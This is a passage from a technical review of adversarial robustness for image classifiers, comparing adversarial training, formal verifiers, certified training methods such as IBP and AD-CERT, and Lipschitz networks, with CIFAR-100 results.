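Let $\delta_{\text{PGD}}$ be the perturbation that the attack finds and $\overline L$ be an upper bound that a verifier can compute. Then

$$L(x+\delta_{\text{PGD}})\;\le\;\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}L(x+\delta)\;\le\;\overline L.$$

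Adversarial training lowers the left-hand side, but a proof requires the right-hand side to be below 0.69. Verifiers usually work with score differences instead, but the logic is the same. The two gaps here cause different problems.

The gap on the left means that the network may be less robust than it looked during training. This gap is moderate. Gonçalves and colleagues found that a PGD-trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 kept 25.17% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack and 21.26% under AutoAttack.

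The gap on the right can be enormous, because nothing in the PGD, TRADES or MART loss depends on $\overline L$. A small example, adapted from one by Mao and colleagues, shows how this can happen. Let two inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ each range over $[-1,1]$, and let the network output a logit margin

$$m = 3-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2),$$

where $\mathrm{ReLU}(s)=\max(0,s)$ is the usual building block of these networks. The simplest verifier tracks the range of each quantity separately. It finds that $x_1+x_2$ lies in $[-2,2]$, the ReLU in $[0,2]$ and $m$ in $[1,3]$. The margin is always positive, so the verifier certifies the prediction.

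A second network computes the same ReLU twice, as $h_1$ and $h_2$, and outputs $3-4h_1+3h_2$. Since $h_1=h_2$, its output is identical to the first network's for every input. Any input that fools one network therefore fools the other, and PGD, TRADES and MART give both the same loss, because these losses depend only on the network's outputs. But the verifier lets $h_1$ and $h_2$ vary independently over $[0,2]$, so its lower bound on the margin is $3-8+0=-5$, and it can't certify the second network.

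Trained networks don't contain exact copies like this, but large positive and negative weights that mostly cancel have the same effect. Certified training discourages such weights by including $\overline L$ in the loss, but adversarial training does not.

### What happens when a verifier runs afterwards

The method in this example is interval bound propagation. For a whole layer with weights $W$ and bias $b$, it describes the box of possible inputs by its centre $\mu$ and its radius $r$ in each coordinate. As Melis and colleagues set out, the box after the layer is

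$$\mu' = W\mu+b,\qquad r'=|W|\,r,$$

where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. Taking absolute values throws away all cancellation. If the absolute weights into each neuron added up to 3, the radius would triple at every layer, and after seven layers a perturbation of 2/255 would have a radius of about 17. That is larger than a typical logit margin. In practice some ReLUs cut the box down along the way, but Mao and colleagues note that the error still grows exponentially with depth.

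Verifiers based on linear bounds do better because they track how each neuron depends on the inputs. They lose precision only at unstable ReLUs, whose input is positive in some parts of the box and negative in others. A stable ReLU either passes its input through unchanged or outputs zero throughout the box, and both are exactly linear. An unstable ReLU has a bend, so the verifier has to enclose its graph in a triangle. For the second toy network, the best linear bounds guarantee a margin of at least $-1$, which is much closer to the true minimum of 1 but still too low to prove robustness.

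A complete verifier removes the error by splitting the problem at the bend. If $s=x_1+x_2$ is positive, both neurons output $s$ and the margin is $3-4s+3s=3-s$, which is at least 1. If $s$ is negative, both output 0 and the margin is 3. The margin is positive in both cases, so the verifier certifies the prediction after one split.

Every unstable ReLU can double the number of cases to check, so thirty of them can produce up to about a billion combinations, and image networks have thousands of ReLUs. Branch-and-bound verifiers avoid checking most combinations by computing linear bounds for a whole group of cases and discarding the group if the bounds already prove robustness. When the bounds are loose, the verifiers can discard few groups. Because the problem is NP-hard, no known method avoids this growth in the worst case.

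Having more classes leaves more to prove, though it doesn't widen the intervals. On CIFAR-100, a certificate requires proof that the true class's score stays above those of all 99 other classes, so a single loose bound is enough to prevent certification.

### What verifiers have proved about these networks

The most systematic results come from the benchmark by Mao and colleagues. They trained a seven-layer convolutional network with PGD and ran MN-BaB, a branch-and-bound verifier, for up to 1,000 seconds per image. All radii are $\ell_\infty$. Besides the CIFAR-10 network at 2/255, whose certified accuracy was roughly zero, they tested four others:

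| Dataset | Radius | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 99.47% | 98.97% | roughly 0 |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 99.43% | 93.83% | roughly 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 78.71% | 35.93% | roughly 0 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 1/255 | 46.78% | 33.16% | roughly 0 |

In every case, "roughly 0" again means that the verifier certified none of the first ten test images within the time limit. Running the verifier on 10,000 images could take 116 days on one machine, which probably explains the small sample.

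The first MNIST row is the most informative. Almost 99% of the images survive AutoAttack at this radius, so most of the ten images are very likely robust, but the verifier ran out of time on all of them. The zero almost certainly reflects the verifier's limits rather than the network's robustness. This is less clear for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, because nearly two thirds of the images have no certificate to find.

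Better adversarial training doesn't fix the low certified accuracy. EDAC, a refinement of PGD training included in the benchmark, raised accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 from 35.93% to 42.48%, but its certified accuracy was also roughly zero. The architecture doesn't explain this result either. Melis and colleagues certified 65.08% of CIFAR-10 images at 2/255 with the same seven-layer design, using a PGD-trained network as a teacher and adding an interval bound to the student's loss.

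Melis and colleagues also list certified accuracies of roughly zero for five PGD-trained teachers. Four of them are probably networks from the benchmark by Mao and colleagues, because their clean and attacked accuracies match exactly, so only the fifth could be independent confirmation.

*Training verified learners with learned verifiers* (2018) found that adversarially trained networks got only the trivial bound, an error of up to 100%. Its verifier was fast and computed bounds without splitting cases, which made failure more likely. Much stronger verifiers have since also failed on networks of moderate size.

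*Formal Local Implication Between Two Neural Networks* (2024) compares an undefended network with two trained by PGD, one at radius 0.1 and one at 0.3. At a perturbation of 0.01, verification tools gave a certified accuracy of 89% for the undefended network and 99% for both PGD-trained ones. At 0.04, certified accuracy fell to 29% for the network trained at 0.1 and to 87% for the one trained at 0.3.

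These figures are consistent with the zeros because the network that kept 87% was certified at less than a seventh of its training radius. A smaller box makes fewer ReLUs unstable, so the verifier has far fewer cases to check, and training at a larger radius leaves some margin around that box. The benchmark by Mao and colleagues certifies networks at the full training radius, where neither advantage applies. Together, the results suggest that adversarial training helps certification at radii well below the training radius. On CIFAR-100, though, researchers usually train and test at the same radius, 8/255.

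*Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (2020) gives similar evidence for binarized networks, which are easier to verify exactly. Training with larger perturbations sped up verification at a fixed radius and raised verifiable accuracy, but it sometimes lowered accuracy under a PGD attack at that radius. If PGD were a good measure of robustness, the two accuracies should have risen together. Part of the apparent advantage of the network with higher PGD accuracy must have come from adversarial examples that PGD missed, or from robust images that the verifier couldn't resolve before timing out.

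In other networks, PGD certainly misses some adversarial examples. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) ran a complete verifier on robustly trained MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers. The verifier found an adversarial example for every test image where PGD had found one, and for some where PGD had failed. On MNIST, PGD missed a larger share as the radius grew.

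The time limit also affects the result. Li and colleagues allowed 60 seconds per image and counted every timeout as a failure to verify, while the main verification competition set a six-hour limit in 2021.

### How the three methods do on CIFAR-100 under attack

The benchmark by Mao and colleagues doesn't include CIFAR-100, so near-zero certified accuracy for PGD, TRADES and MART on that dataset is an extrapolation. It is a fairly safe one, since the usual networks are deeper than the seven-layer network and the usual radius is 8/255. The published figures are empirical. The table gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under AutoAttack at $\ell_\infty$ radius 8/255.

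| Network | Source | PGD | TRADES | MART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Gonçalves and colleagues | 59.26% / 21.26% | 59.02% / 23.05% | 57.92% / 22.19% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | Gonçalves and colleagues | 62.71% / 23.70% | 61.88% / 25.51% | 61.39% / 23.96% |
| WideResNet-28-4 | Ye and colleagues | 53.69% / 24.42% | – | – |

Certified accuracy can't exceed accuracy under attack, so even a perfect verifier could certify at most 21.26% of the test images for the PGD-trained ResNet-18.

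From CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100, accuracy under attack falls proportionally more than clean accuracy. With the same ResNet-18, radius and attack, the three methods kept 52% to 56% of their clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 36% to 39% on CIFAR-100. This is consistent with decision boundaries lying closer to the images when there are more classes and fewer examples of each. The gap is already present before any verifier is used.

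TRADES beats PGD and MART in both rows where all three appear, but it leads PGD by less than two points, so the ranking isn't reliable. On Tiny ImageNet, Gonçalves and colleagues found that TRADES did worst with a ResNet-18, at 14.80%, compared with 16.42% for PGD and 16.92% for MART.

Differences between laboratories are about as large. The WideResNet-28-4 is much smaller than the WideResNet-34-10, but its PGD figure is higher. Ye and colleagues trained for 200 epochs, averaged over three random seeds and kept the version of each network that did best against a PGD attack on the test set. Adversarially trained networks often become less robust late in training, so this choice can matter a good deal, and choosing on the test set slightly inflates the result. The lower clean accuracy (53.69% against 62.71%) also suggests that the network trades off accuracy and robustness differently.

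All these figures are baselines from papers that propose a better method, so their authors had little incentive to tune them. *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification* (2025) reports 26.09% under AutoAttack for its own method with a ResNet-18. This is 1.96 points above the best of PGD, TRADES, MART and one other method, which puts that baseline at 24.13%, about a point more than the best ResNet-18 baseline in the table. The new methods in the other two papers also beat their baselines by a few points, reaching 28.22% with the WideResNet-34-10 and 27.63% with the WideResNet-28-4.

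The choice of attack affects measured accuracy more than the choice among the three losses. For the PGD-trained ResNet-18, Gonçalves and colleagues report 29.83% accuracy after a single-step attack, 25.17% after 20 PGD steps, 24.16% after 100 steps and 21.26% under AutoAttack. Adding their own module to this network raised accuracy by 7.2 points against 20 PGD steps but only 3.1 points against AutoAttack, so testing with PGD alone would have made the improvement look more than twice as large.

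Papers that report AutoAttack results don't always run the standard test. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) saves time by using a quarter of the test images and 40 attack steps instead of 100. Its accuracies are about half a point higher than those on RobustBench, the public leaderboard. This difference is around a quarter of the gap between PGD and TRADES in the table.

### Three meanings of a reported "certified accuracy"

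When a paper reports a "certified accuracy" for a network trained with PGD, TRADES or MART, the figure may come from a verifier run on the network itself or from randomized smoothing, which can use any network as its base classifier. It may also be accuracy under attack, mislabeled as certified. The details given with the figure usually show which it is.

| What the figure is | What should appear with it | What it describes |
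|---|---|---|
| Verifier's result | Name of the verifier, time limit, number of images, often an $\ell_\infty$ radius | A lower bound for the trained network |
| Smoothing result | Noise level, number of noisy copies, failure probability, usually an $\ell_2$ radius | A lower bound for the majority vote, not for the network on its own |
| Attack result | Name of the attack, number of steps, step size | An upper bound for the trained network |

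"Robust accuracy" has different meanings in different papers. Gonçalves and colleagues use it for accuracy after an attack. Brau and colleagues use it for the true share of predictions that are both robust and correct, which usually can't be computed, and call the lower bound on that share "certified robust accuracy". Accuracy after an attack is only an upper bound on the true share, so copying it into a table that follows Brau and colleagues' usage can misrepresent it as a guarantee.

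Probabilistic robustness can also be mistaken for a certificate. Zhang and colleagues define it as the probability that a prediction stays correct under random perturbations. For a PGD-trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it was 99.63% at radius 0.03, averaged over the images that the network classified correctly before perturbation. The same network's accuracy under AutoAttack was 46.34%. An ordinary network scored 97.64% on the random test and 0% under AutoAttack. Adversarial examples fill so little of the box of allowed perturbations that random sampling almost never finds one, so a network can score high on this measure and still have no robustness to attacks.

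When the details are missing, the size of a figure can help show whether it was certified. A certified accuracy of 25% listed for a TRADES-trained WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-100 at $\ell_\infty$ radius 8/255 would almost certainly be an attack result. Such a network has 25.51% accuracy under AutoAttack, so a verifier would have had to certify nearly every image that survived the attack, whereas MN-BaB certified fewer than one in ten on a smaller network with easier data. A smoothing certificate would need an $\ell_2$ radius of 1.74, and at that radius smoothed classifiers reach only about 25% on CIFAR-10, which has a tenth as many classes.

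## Networks trained so that a deterministic certificate succeeds

Verifiers fail on adversarially trained networks largely because the training loss does not keep the verifiers' bounds tight. Certified training includes a computed bound in the loss, usually for $\ell_\infty$ perturbations. Lipschitz networks limit how much each layer can amplify a change in its input, usually measured in $\ell_2$. Both approaches produce deterministic certificates for a large share of test images, but they considerably reduce clean accuracy.

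### Interval bounds as a training loss

Interval bound propagation (IBP) can be used for training as well as verification. Researchers compute the cross-entropy loss from the worst score differences that the final box of possible outputs allows, instead of the actual differences. This gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss, so a value below 0.69 certifies the prediction.

A network with two inputs and two hidden neurons, $h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)$ and $h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$, shows what this loss does. The network predicts class A when its output is positive and class B when it is negative. An attacker can change each input by up to 0.1.

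| Example | Range of $h_1$ | Range of $h_2$ | True range of $h_1-h_2-0.5$ | IBP range of $h_1-h_2-0.5$ | Range of $0.5-h_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.4), class A | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.0 to 0.4 | 0.1 to 0.5 | −0.1 to 0.7 | 0.1 to 0.5 |
| (0.9, 0.1), class B | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.6 to 1.0 | −0.5 to −0.1 | −0.7 to 0.1 | −0.5 to −0.1 |
| (1.0, 0.4), class A | 1.2 to 1.6 | 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.1 to 0.5 | −0.1 to 0.7 | −0.3 to 0.1 |

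The output $h_1-h_2-0.5$ is robustly correct on all three examples because $x_1$ cancels, leaving $2x_2-0.5$. IBP treats $h_1$ and $h_2$ as if they varied independently, so it certifies none of the examples. For the first example, the true worst-case loss is 0.64 and the IBP loss is 0.74.

If the training set contained only the first two examples, IBP training could reduce the weight on $h_1$ to zero. The resulting output, $0.5-h_2$, is just as robust on those two examples, and IBP can certify both. But it mislabels the third example. No choice of output weights lets IBP certify both the second and third examples, because their ranges touch or overlap on each neuron. Training on the IBP loss therefore has to leave at least one of them uncertified, even though a robust classifier for all three exists.

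A hidden neuron that computed $x_2$ directly would avoid this, and real training can change the hidden neurons too. But in a deep network, the loss penalises every weight that widens the intervals, including weights that the network needs to tell classes apart. Researchers call this over-regularisation by IBP.

In the benchmark by Mao and colleagues, an IBP-trained network for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 had a certified accuracy of 55.99% and an accuracy under attack of 56.10%, so the certificates miss almost none of the network's robustness. But its clean accuracy was only 67.49%, compared with 91.27% for the same architecture with ordinary training.

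Training with tighter bounds often produces worse networks. Mao and colleagues cite studies that attribute this to the loss surface, which becomes less smooth or even discontinuous when the bounds are tighter. In their tests, CROWN-IBP, which adds linear bounds to IBP, gained about one point of certified accuracy over IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and lost nearly three at 8/255. The original CROWN-IBP computed a separate bound for each class, which required too much computation for the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet. A later version bounds the loss directly, so it doesn't need a bound for each class.

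### Mixing attack losses with bounds

The most successful methods since then have used IBP more sparingly. SABR runs an attack first and then propagates only a small box around the perturbed image it finds. TAPS splits the network in two, using IBP for the first part and a PGD attack for the second, so that the overestimate from one partly cancels the underestimate from the other. STAPS combines the two ideas. MTL-IBP simply takes a weighted average:

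$$L_{\text{MTL-IBP}}=(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{PGD}}+\alpha\,L_{\text{IBP}}.$$

These losses are no longer guaranteed upper bounds on the worst-case loss. The certificates are still valid because a separate verifier checks the finished network. The training loss only has to produce a network that the verifier can certify.

AD-CERT, which Melis and colleagues published in June 2026, replaces the attack term with distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher. The teacher is an adversarially trained network with the same architecture. Write $p_T$ and $p_S$ for the class probabilities of teacher and student. The loss is

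$$L_{\text{AD-CERT}}=(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_T(x)\,\|\,p_S(x+\delta)\big)+\alpha\,L_{\text{IBP}},$$

where $\delta$ comes from a PGD attack on the student. The student learns to give the attacked image the probabilities that the teacher gives the clean one.

Soft targets give the attack term a finite optimal margin. Ordinary cross-entropy keeps falling as the logit margin grows, but with distillation, the optimal margin between classes $i$ and $j$ is the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probabilities. If the teacher gives the true class 0.8 and a rival 0.1, the optimal margin is $\log 8$, or about 2.1. Melis and colleagues suggest that this makes the loss smoother, although they don't isolate the effect.

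The student has to be trained on attacked images. In a test at 2/255 without the IBP term, a student that matched the teacher only on clean images had 89.89% clean accuracy but 30.72% accuracy under AutoAttack. A student trained on attacked images had 88.64% clean accuracy and 73.62% under AutoAttack.

The weight $\alpha$ is small. On Tiny ImageNet, Melis and colleagues tried values from 0.0005 to 0.05. Lowering $\alpha$ raised clean accuracy and accuracy under attack across this range. Certified accuracy also rose at first, then fell sharply once the bound had too little influence.

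### How much certified training achieves

The table gives clean accuracy, accuracy under attack and certified accuracy, in that order. All the networks have the same seven-layer architecture. The AD-CERT row comes from Melis and colleagues and the rest from Mao and colleagues.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.49 / 56.10 / 55.99 | 48.51 / 35.48 / 35.28 | 26.77 / 19.84 / 19.82 |
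| CROWN-IBP | 67.60 / 57.28 / 57.11 | 48.25 / 32.77 / 32.59 | 28.44 / 22.31 / 22.14 |
| SABR | 77.86 / 65.56 / 63.61 | 52.71 / 36.11 / 35.34 | 30.58 / 21.16 / 20.96 |
| TAPS | 74.44 / 62.62 / 61.27 | 49.96 / 35.69 / 35.25 | 28.64 / 21.71 / 21.58 |
| STAPS | 77.05 / 66.09 / 64.21 | 51.49 / 35.54 / 35.11 | 30.63 / 22.57 / 22.31 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82 / 67.69 / 64.41 | 54.28 / 36.02 / 35.41 | 35.97 / 28.49 / 27.73 |
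| AD-CERT | 79.21 / 68.39 / 65.08 | 53.69 / 36.69 / 35.84 | 40.06 / 31.14 / 28.19 |

The middle figures aren't strictly comparable. The AD-CERT row uses AutoAttack, while for the other rows Mao and colleagues combined PGD with the search for counterexamples in their branch-and-bound verifier, which they describe as slightly stronger on networks of this kind.

Compared with IBP, the mixing in AD-CERT raises certified accuracy at 2/255 by nine points and clean accuracy by almost twelve. At 8/255, it raises certified accuracy by only about half a point, and most of the benefit is in clean accuracy.

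A comparison with adversarial training helps explain the small gain at 8/255. The PGD-trained network with this architecture has 35.93% accuracy under AutoAttack, so AD-CERT can certify about as much robustness as PGD training appears to deliver. However, AD-CERT's clean accuracy is 25 points lower than PGD's 78.71%. There is still some room for improvement, since stronger adversarial training with EDAC reached 42.48% under AutoAttack.

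On Tiny ImageNet, the architecture accounts for a large part of the low accuracy. Even with ordinary training, this network labels only 47.96% of clean images correctly. Its certified accuracy of 28.19% is quite high compared with the 33.16% accuracy that PGD training achieves under AutoAttack. Neither group tested CIFAR-100, so the Tiny ImageNet results are the closest evidence these experiments offer about certified training with many classes.

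AD-CERT improves on the best earlier certified accuracies for this kind of network by only 0.3 to 0.5 points. Those accuracies were 64.60%, 35.52% and 27.88%, all from CC-DIST, which distils the teacher's internal features instead of its output. Sampling error on 10,000 test images is about half a point, and Melis and colleagues used a different verifier from the one used for most of the baseline figures. In a second experiment with the same main settings, AD-CERT's certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 shifted by 0.12 and 0.24 points.

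In that second experiment, CC-DIST also reaches a certified accuracy of only 59.80% at 2/255, 5.4 points below AD-CERT. CC-DIST's original figure is nearly five points higher, so most of this gap probably comes from the choice of teacher and settings. Melis and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning could narrow the gap.

Poor tuning has also distorted earlier comparisons. Mao and colleagues raised IBP's certified accuracy at 2/255 from a published 52.85% to 55.99% by using better settings and correcting the treatment of batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's values using statistics of the current batch. At 8/255, tuning both methods reduced MTL-IBP's lead over IBP from the published 0.47 points to 0.13.

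At 8/255, changing the architecture raises certified accuracy more than any of these losses does. Melis and colleagues list SortNet, which is 1-Lipschitz by design, with 40.39% certified and 54.84% clean accuracy. Its certified accuracy is 4.5 points higher than AD-CERT's, and its clean accuracy is slightly higher. On Tiny ImageNet at 1/255, however, SortNet's certified accuracy is only 18.18%, lower than plain IBP's.

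### From a Lipschitz constant to a certified radius

SortNet's result at 8/255 suggests that building the bound into the network can work better than adding it to the loss. Most work on Lipschitz networks, including nearly all of it on CIFAR-100, builds in a bound for $\ell_2$ perturbations.

Let $F(x)$ be the vector of class scores and $L$ its Lipschitz constant, so that a perturbation $\delta$ moves the score vector by some $v$ with $\|v\|_2\le L\|\delta\|_2$. The true class's lead over class $j$ then changes by $v_y-v_j$. The worst case is a $v$ that lowers the true class's score and raises the rival's by equal amounts, leaving all other scores alone. Each of the two scores then moves by $\|v\|_2/\sqrt2$, so the lead shrinks by $\sqrt2\,\|v\|_2$. Therefore

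$$F_y(x+\delta)-F_j(x+\delta)\;\ge\;F_y(x)-F_j(x)-\sqrt2\,L\,\|\delta\|_2 .$$

The label can't change while the right-hand side is positive for every $j$. With $M$ for the logit margin, the certified radius is

$$r=\frac{M}{L\sqrt2}.$$

A 1-Lipschitz network needs a margin of $\sqrt2\times36/255\approx0.20$ to certify a radius of 36/255, and a margin of about 0.60 for 108/255. The required margin is the same for any number of classes. The number of classes matters only because the margin is measured against the highest-scoring rival, and with 99 rivals, one is more likely to score highly than with fewer.

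The formula also explains the contrast that Brau and colleagues plot. The margin of their ResNet-56 falls from 10.2 to zero within a distance of about 0.07, so its Lipschitz constant is at least $10.2/(0.07\sqrt2)$, or about 103. The 1-Lipschitz network's certified radius of about 0.24 covers perturbations of 36/255 (0.14) but not 72/255 (0.28).

Computing this certificate takes a single pass through the network. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021), which introduced the GloRo method, contrasts this single pass with the 100,000 noisy copies per image that randomized smoothing may need. *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* by Hu, Zou and colleagues (2023) reports certifying all 50,000 ImageNet validation images in less than a minute.

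### Keeping the constant small and known

The Lipschitz constant of a layer with weight matrix $W$ is the spectral norm of $W$, the largest factor by which $W$ can stretch a vector. Common activation functions such as ReLU never increase the distance between two inputs, so the product of all the layers' spectral norms is an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant.

The product of the layers' spectral norms can be far larger than the network's true Lipschitz constant. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has a spectral norm of 2, so the bound is 4, but together they leave the input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. The bound is loose because the second layer shrinks the direction that the first layer stretches most.

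Orthogonal matrices avoid this problem. They rotate or reflect vectors without changing their length, so there is no stretching or shrinking to miscount, and a chain of them has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1. Researchers enforce this property in several ways:

- Cayley layers pass unconstrained weights through a formula that always returns an orthogonal matrix.
- AOL (almost-orthogonal layers) rescales each column according to how much it overlaps with the others. The result is always 1-Lipschitz and usually ends up close to orthogonal.
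- GloRo leaves the weights free, estimates the spectral norms during training and includes them in the loss.
- LipNeXt starts with orthogonal matrices and changes them only by further rotations.

The choice of activation function also affects certified accuracy. ReLU sets negative values to zero, which shrinks the signal. MaxMin takes values in pairs and outputs the larger and the smaller, so it keeps both. *Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reports that switching from ReLU to MaxMin raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 36/255 from 54.3% to 60.7%.

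Huang and colleagues mainly proposed replacing the global Lipschitz constant with a local one. A global constant has to hold for every pair of inputs, however far apart, and they argue that this over-regularises the network. Their method finds neurons whose output doesn't change within the ball around an image, then deletes the matching rows and columns of the weight matrices before computing the spectral norms. Training encouraged the network to have many such neurons, and the method could delete more than 45% of rows and columns.

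GloRo, which uses a global bound, reached 60.0% on the same test, only 0.7 points less, without computing spectral norms separately for each image. The gap may be small partly because a network trained with the global bound adapts to it. Hu, Zou and colleagues cite a result from the GloRo paper that, for such networks, the global bound has the same potential for certification as the local one.

Added depth is harder to use effectively. A standard residual block computes $x+g(x)$, where $g$ is a small network, and the usual bound on the block's Lipschitz constant is $1+K_g$, where $K_g$ is the Lipschitz constant of $g$. This bound is exact only if the changes in $x$ and $g(x)$ point the same way when $g$ stretches its input most, which is unlikely in high dimensions. Hu and colleagues therefore designed LiResNet, in which $g$ is a single convolution. This makes the whole block one linear map,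 so its spectral norm can be computed directly.

LiResNet's certified accuracy on CIFAR-100 at a radius of 36/255 rose from 37.2% with 6 blocks to 37.8% with 12 and 38.0% with 18. A conventional residual network stayed at about 33.5%. A plain convolutional network fell from 36.5% with 6 blocks to 35.0% with 12, and didn't converge with 18.

### Losses that enlarge the margin

Ordinary cross-entropy is poorly suited to 1-Lipschitz networks because it is low only when the scores differ by more than such a network can produce. Having more classes makes this worse.

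One solution is to subtract an offset $m$ from the true class's score and divide all the scores by a temperature $t$:

$$\ell=t\cdot\log\Big(1+\sum_{j\ne y}e^{-(F_y-F_j-m)/t}\Big).$$

The offset is the margin at which an image starts to count as correct in the loss. Brau and colleagues give $L\sqrt2\,r$ as a typical value for a target radius $r$. The temperature determines how quickly the loss's gradient shrinks once the margin exceeds the offset.

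Suppose, for example, there are 100 classes and no offset, and the true class's score exceeds every other score by the same amount. The loss pushes up the true class's score with a strength equal to one minus that class's probability.

| Margin | Push at $t=1$ | Push at $t=0.05$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 0.20 (certifies 36/255) | 0.99 | 0.64 |
| 0.60 (certifies 108/255) | 0.98 | 0.0006 |

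At the high temperature, training pushes an image already certified at 108/255 almost as hard as one on the decision boundary. This enlarges margins that are already large and leaves less of the network's limited capacity for images it still gets wrong. At the low temperature, training focuses nearly entirely on images with small margins. This agrees with Brau and colleagues' account that higher temperatures improve certified accuracy at large radii but reduce clean accuracy more.

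GloRo builds the target radius into an additional class, usually written $\bot$, for "not certified". If the network predicts class $j$, the score of the extra class is

$$f_\bot=\max_{i\ne j}\,\big\{f_i+r\,K_{ji}\big\},$$

where $K_{ji}$ is the Lipschitz constant of the difference between scores $j$ and $i$. It is the best score that any rival could reach, relative to the prediction, within radius $r$. The prediction is certified if it still beats $f_\bot$. Ordinary cross-entropy over all the classes, including the extra one, then rewards certified predictions.

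With many classes, the maximum in this formula causes a problem because lowering one rival's score can leave another almost as threatening. Suppose that the true class scores 1.00 and three rivals score 0.85, 0.83 and 0.10, with a required margin of 0.20. The extra class scores 1.05 because of the first rival. If the next update lowers that rival to 0.75, the extra class still scores 1.03 because of the second. Hu and colleagues compare this to whack-a-mole. During the first 100 epochs, the most threatening rival changed from one epoch to the next for more than 30% of Tiny ImageNet images, but only about 10% of CIFAR-10 images.

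Their alternative, EMMA (Efficient Margin Maximization), adds a handicap to every rival at once:

$$\ell_{\text{EMMA}}=-\log\frac{e^{f_y}}{\sum_i e^{f_i+\tilde r_i K_{yi}}},\qquad \tilde r_i=\min\Big(r,\;\max\Big(0,\;\frac{f_y-f_i}{K_{yi}}\Big)\Big),$$

with no handicap for the true class itself. The value $\tilde r_i$ is the radius already certified against rival $i$, capped at the target. In the example, the rivals at 0.85 and 0.83 are both raised to 1.00, level with the true class, so the loss pushes both of them down together. The third rival only rises to 0.30, so it gets about half as much push as each of the other two. If a rival is ahead of the true class, its handicap is zero, so the network first learns to label the image correctly.

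Hu and colleagues measured a small benefit from EMMA over an earlier GloRo loss modelled on TRADES. With LiResNet, certified accuracy at 36/255 rose by 0.1 points on CIFAR-10, 0.5 on CIFAR-100 and 1.5 on Tiny ImageNet, so the gain grew with the number of classes, as expected from the explanation. With a plain convolutional network, the gains on the same datasets were 0.4, 1.0 and 0.8 points, which don't increase steadily with the number of classes.

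BRONet, a 2025 network of orthogonal layers, uses a logit-annealing loss. According to Brau and colleagues, the loss puts less weight on images whose margin is already well above the target, which frees capacity for the other images. A high temperature has the opposite effect.

### Results on CIFAR-100

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) collects results for networks trained without generated images. The table gives its CIFAR-100 figures for five methods, with certified accuracy at three $\ell_2$ radii.

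| Network | Parameters | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 | Share of clean accuracy kept at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL Large | 136M | 43.7% | 33.7% | 26.3% | 20.7% | 47% |
| SLL X-Large | 236M | 47.8% | 36.7% | 28.3% | 22.2% | 46% |
| LiResNet | 83M | 53.0% | 40.2% | 28.3% | 19.2% | 36% |
| BRONet | 68M | 54.3% | 40.2% | 29.1% | 20.3% | 37% |
| LipNeXt, small | 64M | 53.3% | 41.3% | 30.5% | 21.8% | 41% |
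| LipNeXt, large | 256M | 57.4% | 44.1% | 31.9% | 22.2% | 39% |

AOL and SLL, a related method that builds 1-Lipschitz residual layers, favour large radii and lose clean accuracy as a result. AOL's clean accuracy is 9.3 points below LiResNet's. Its certified accuracy is 6.5 points lower at 36/255 and 2.0 points lower at 72/255, but 1.5 points higher at 108/255. SLL matches the large LipNeXt's certified accuracy at 108/255, but its clean accuracy is almost ten points lower.

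These networks also differ in architecture and size, so the loss can't explain all the differences in their results. When Hu, Zou and colleagues put SLL layers into their own, smaller architecture, certified accuracy on CIFAR-100 at radius 36/255 was 30.2%, compared with 36.5% for the SLL version with 236 million parameters. They conclude that SLL's results depend mainly on its size. ImageNet provides cleaner evidence for the trade-off. The largest LipNeXt has 57.0% clean accuracy there when trained for radius 36/255 and 41.0% when trained for radius 1.

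The same trade-off looks less attractive on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10. At radius 108/255, AOL certifies 49.0% on CIFAR-10, compared with 43.3% for the large LipNeXt, but on CIFAR-100 it is 1.5 points behind. AOL keeps 68% of its clean accuracy at this radius on CIFAR-10 and 47% on CIFAR-100. Lower clean accuracy also leaves fewer images to certify, which matters more when fewer than half are classified correctly to begin with.

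LipNeXt and LiResNet both use EMMA, so the difference between them is more likely to come from architecture. The small LipNeXt has fewer parameters than LiResNet and about the same clean accuracy, but its certified accuracy at radius 108/255 is 2.6 points higher. LipNeXt mixes neighbouring positions by shifting some channels one step sideways or up and down between multiplications by orthogonal matrices, and it doesn't use convolutions. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson prove that a single-channel convolution with wrap-around edges preserves all distances only if it is a shift, possibly with a change of sign, so any other convolution of this kind would loosen the bound.

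Quadrupling LipNeXt's size raises clean accuracy by 4.1 points, certified accuracy at radius 36/255 by 2.8 points, and certified accuracy at 108/255 by only 0.4. The extra capacity mostly helps on images that the smaller network mislabels or barely certifies. Beyond this size, clean accuracy kept rising but certified accuracy began to fall. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson attribute this to overfitting on a small dataset and use generated images to counter it.

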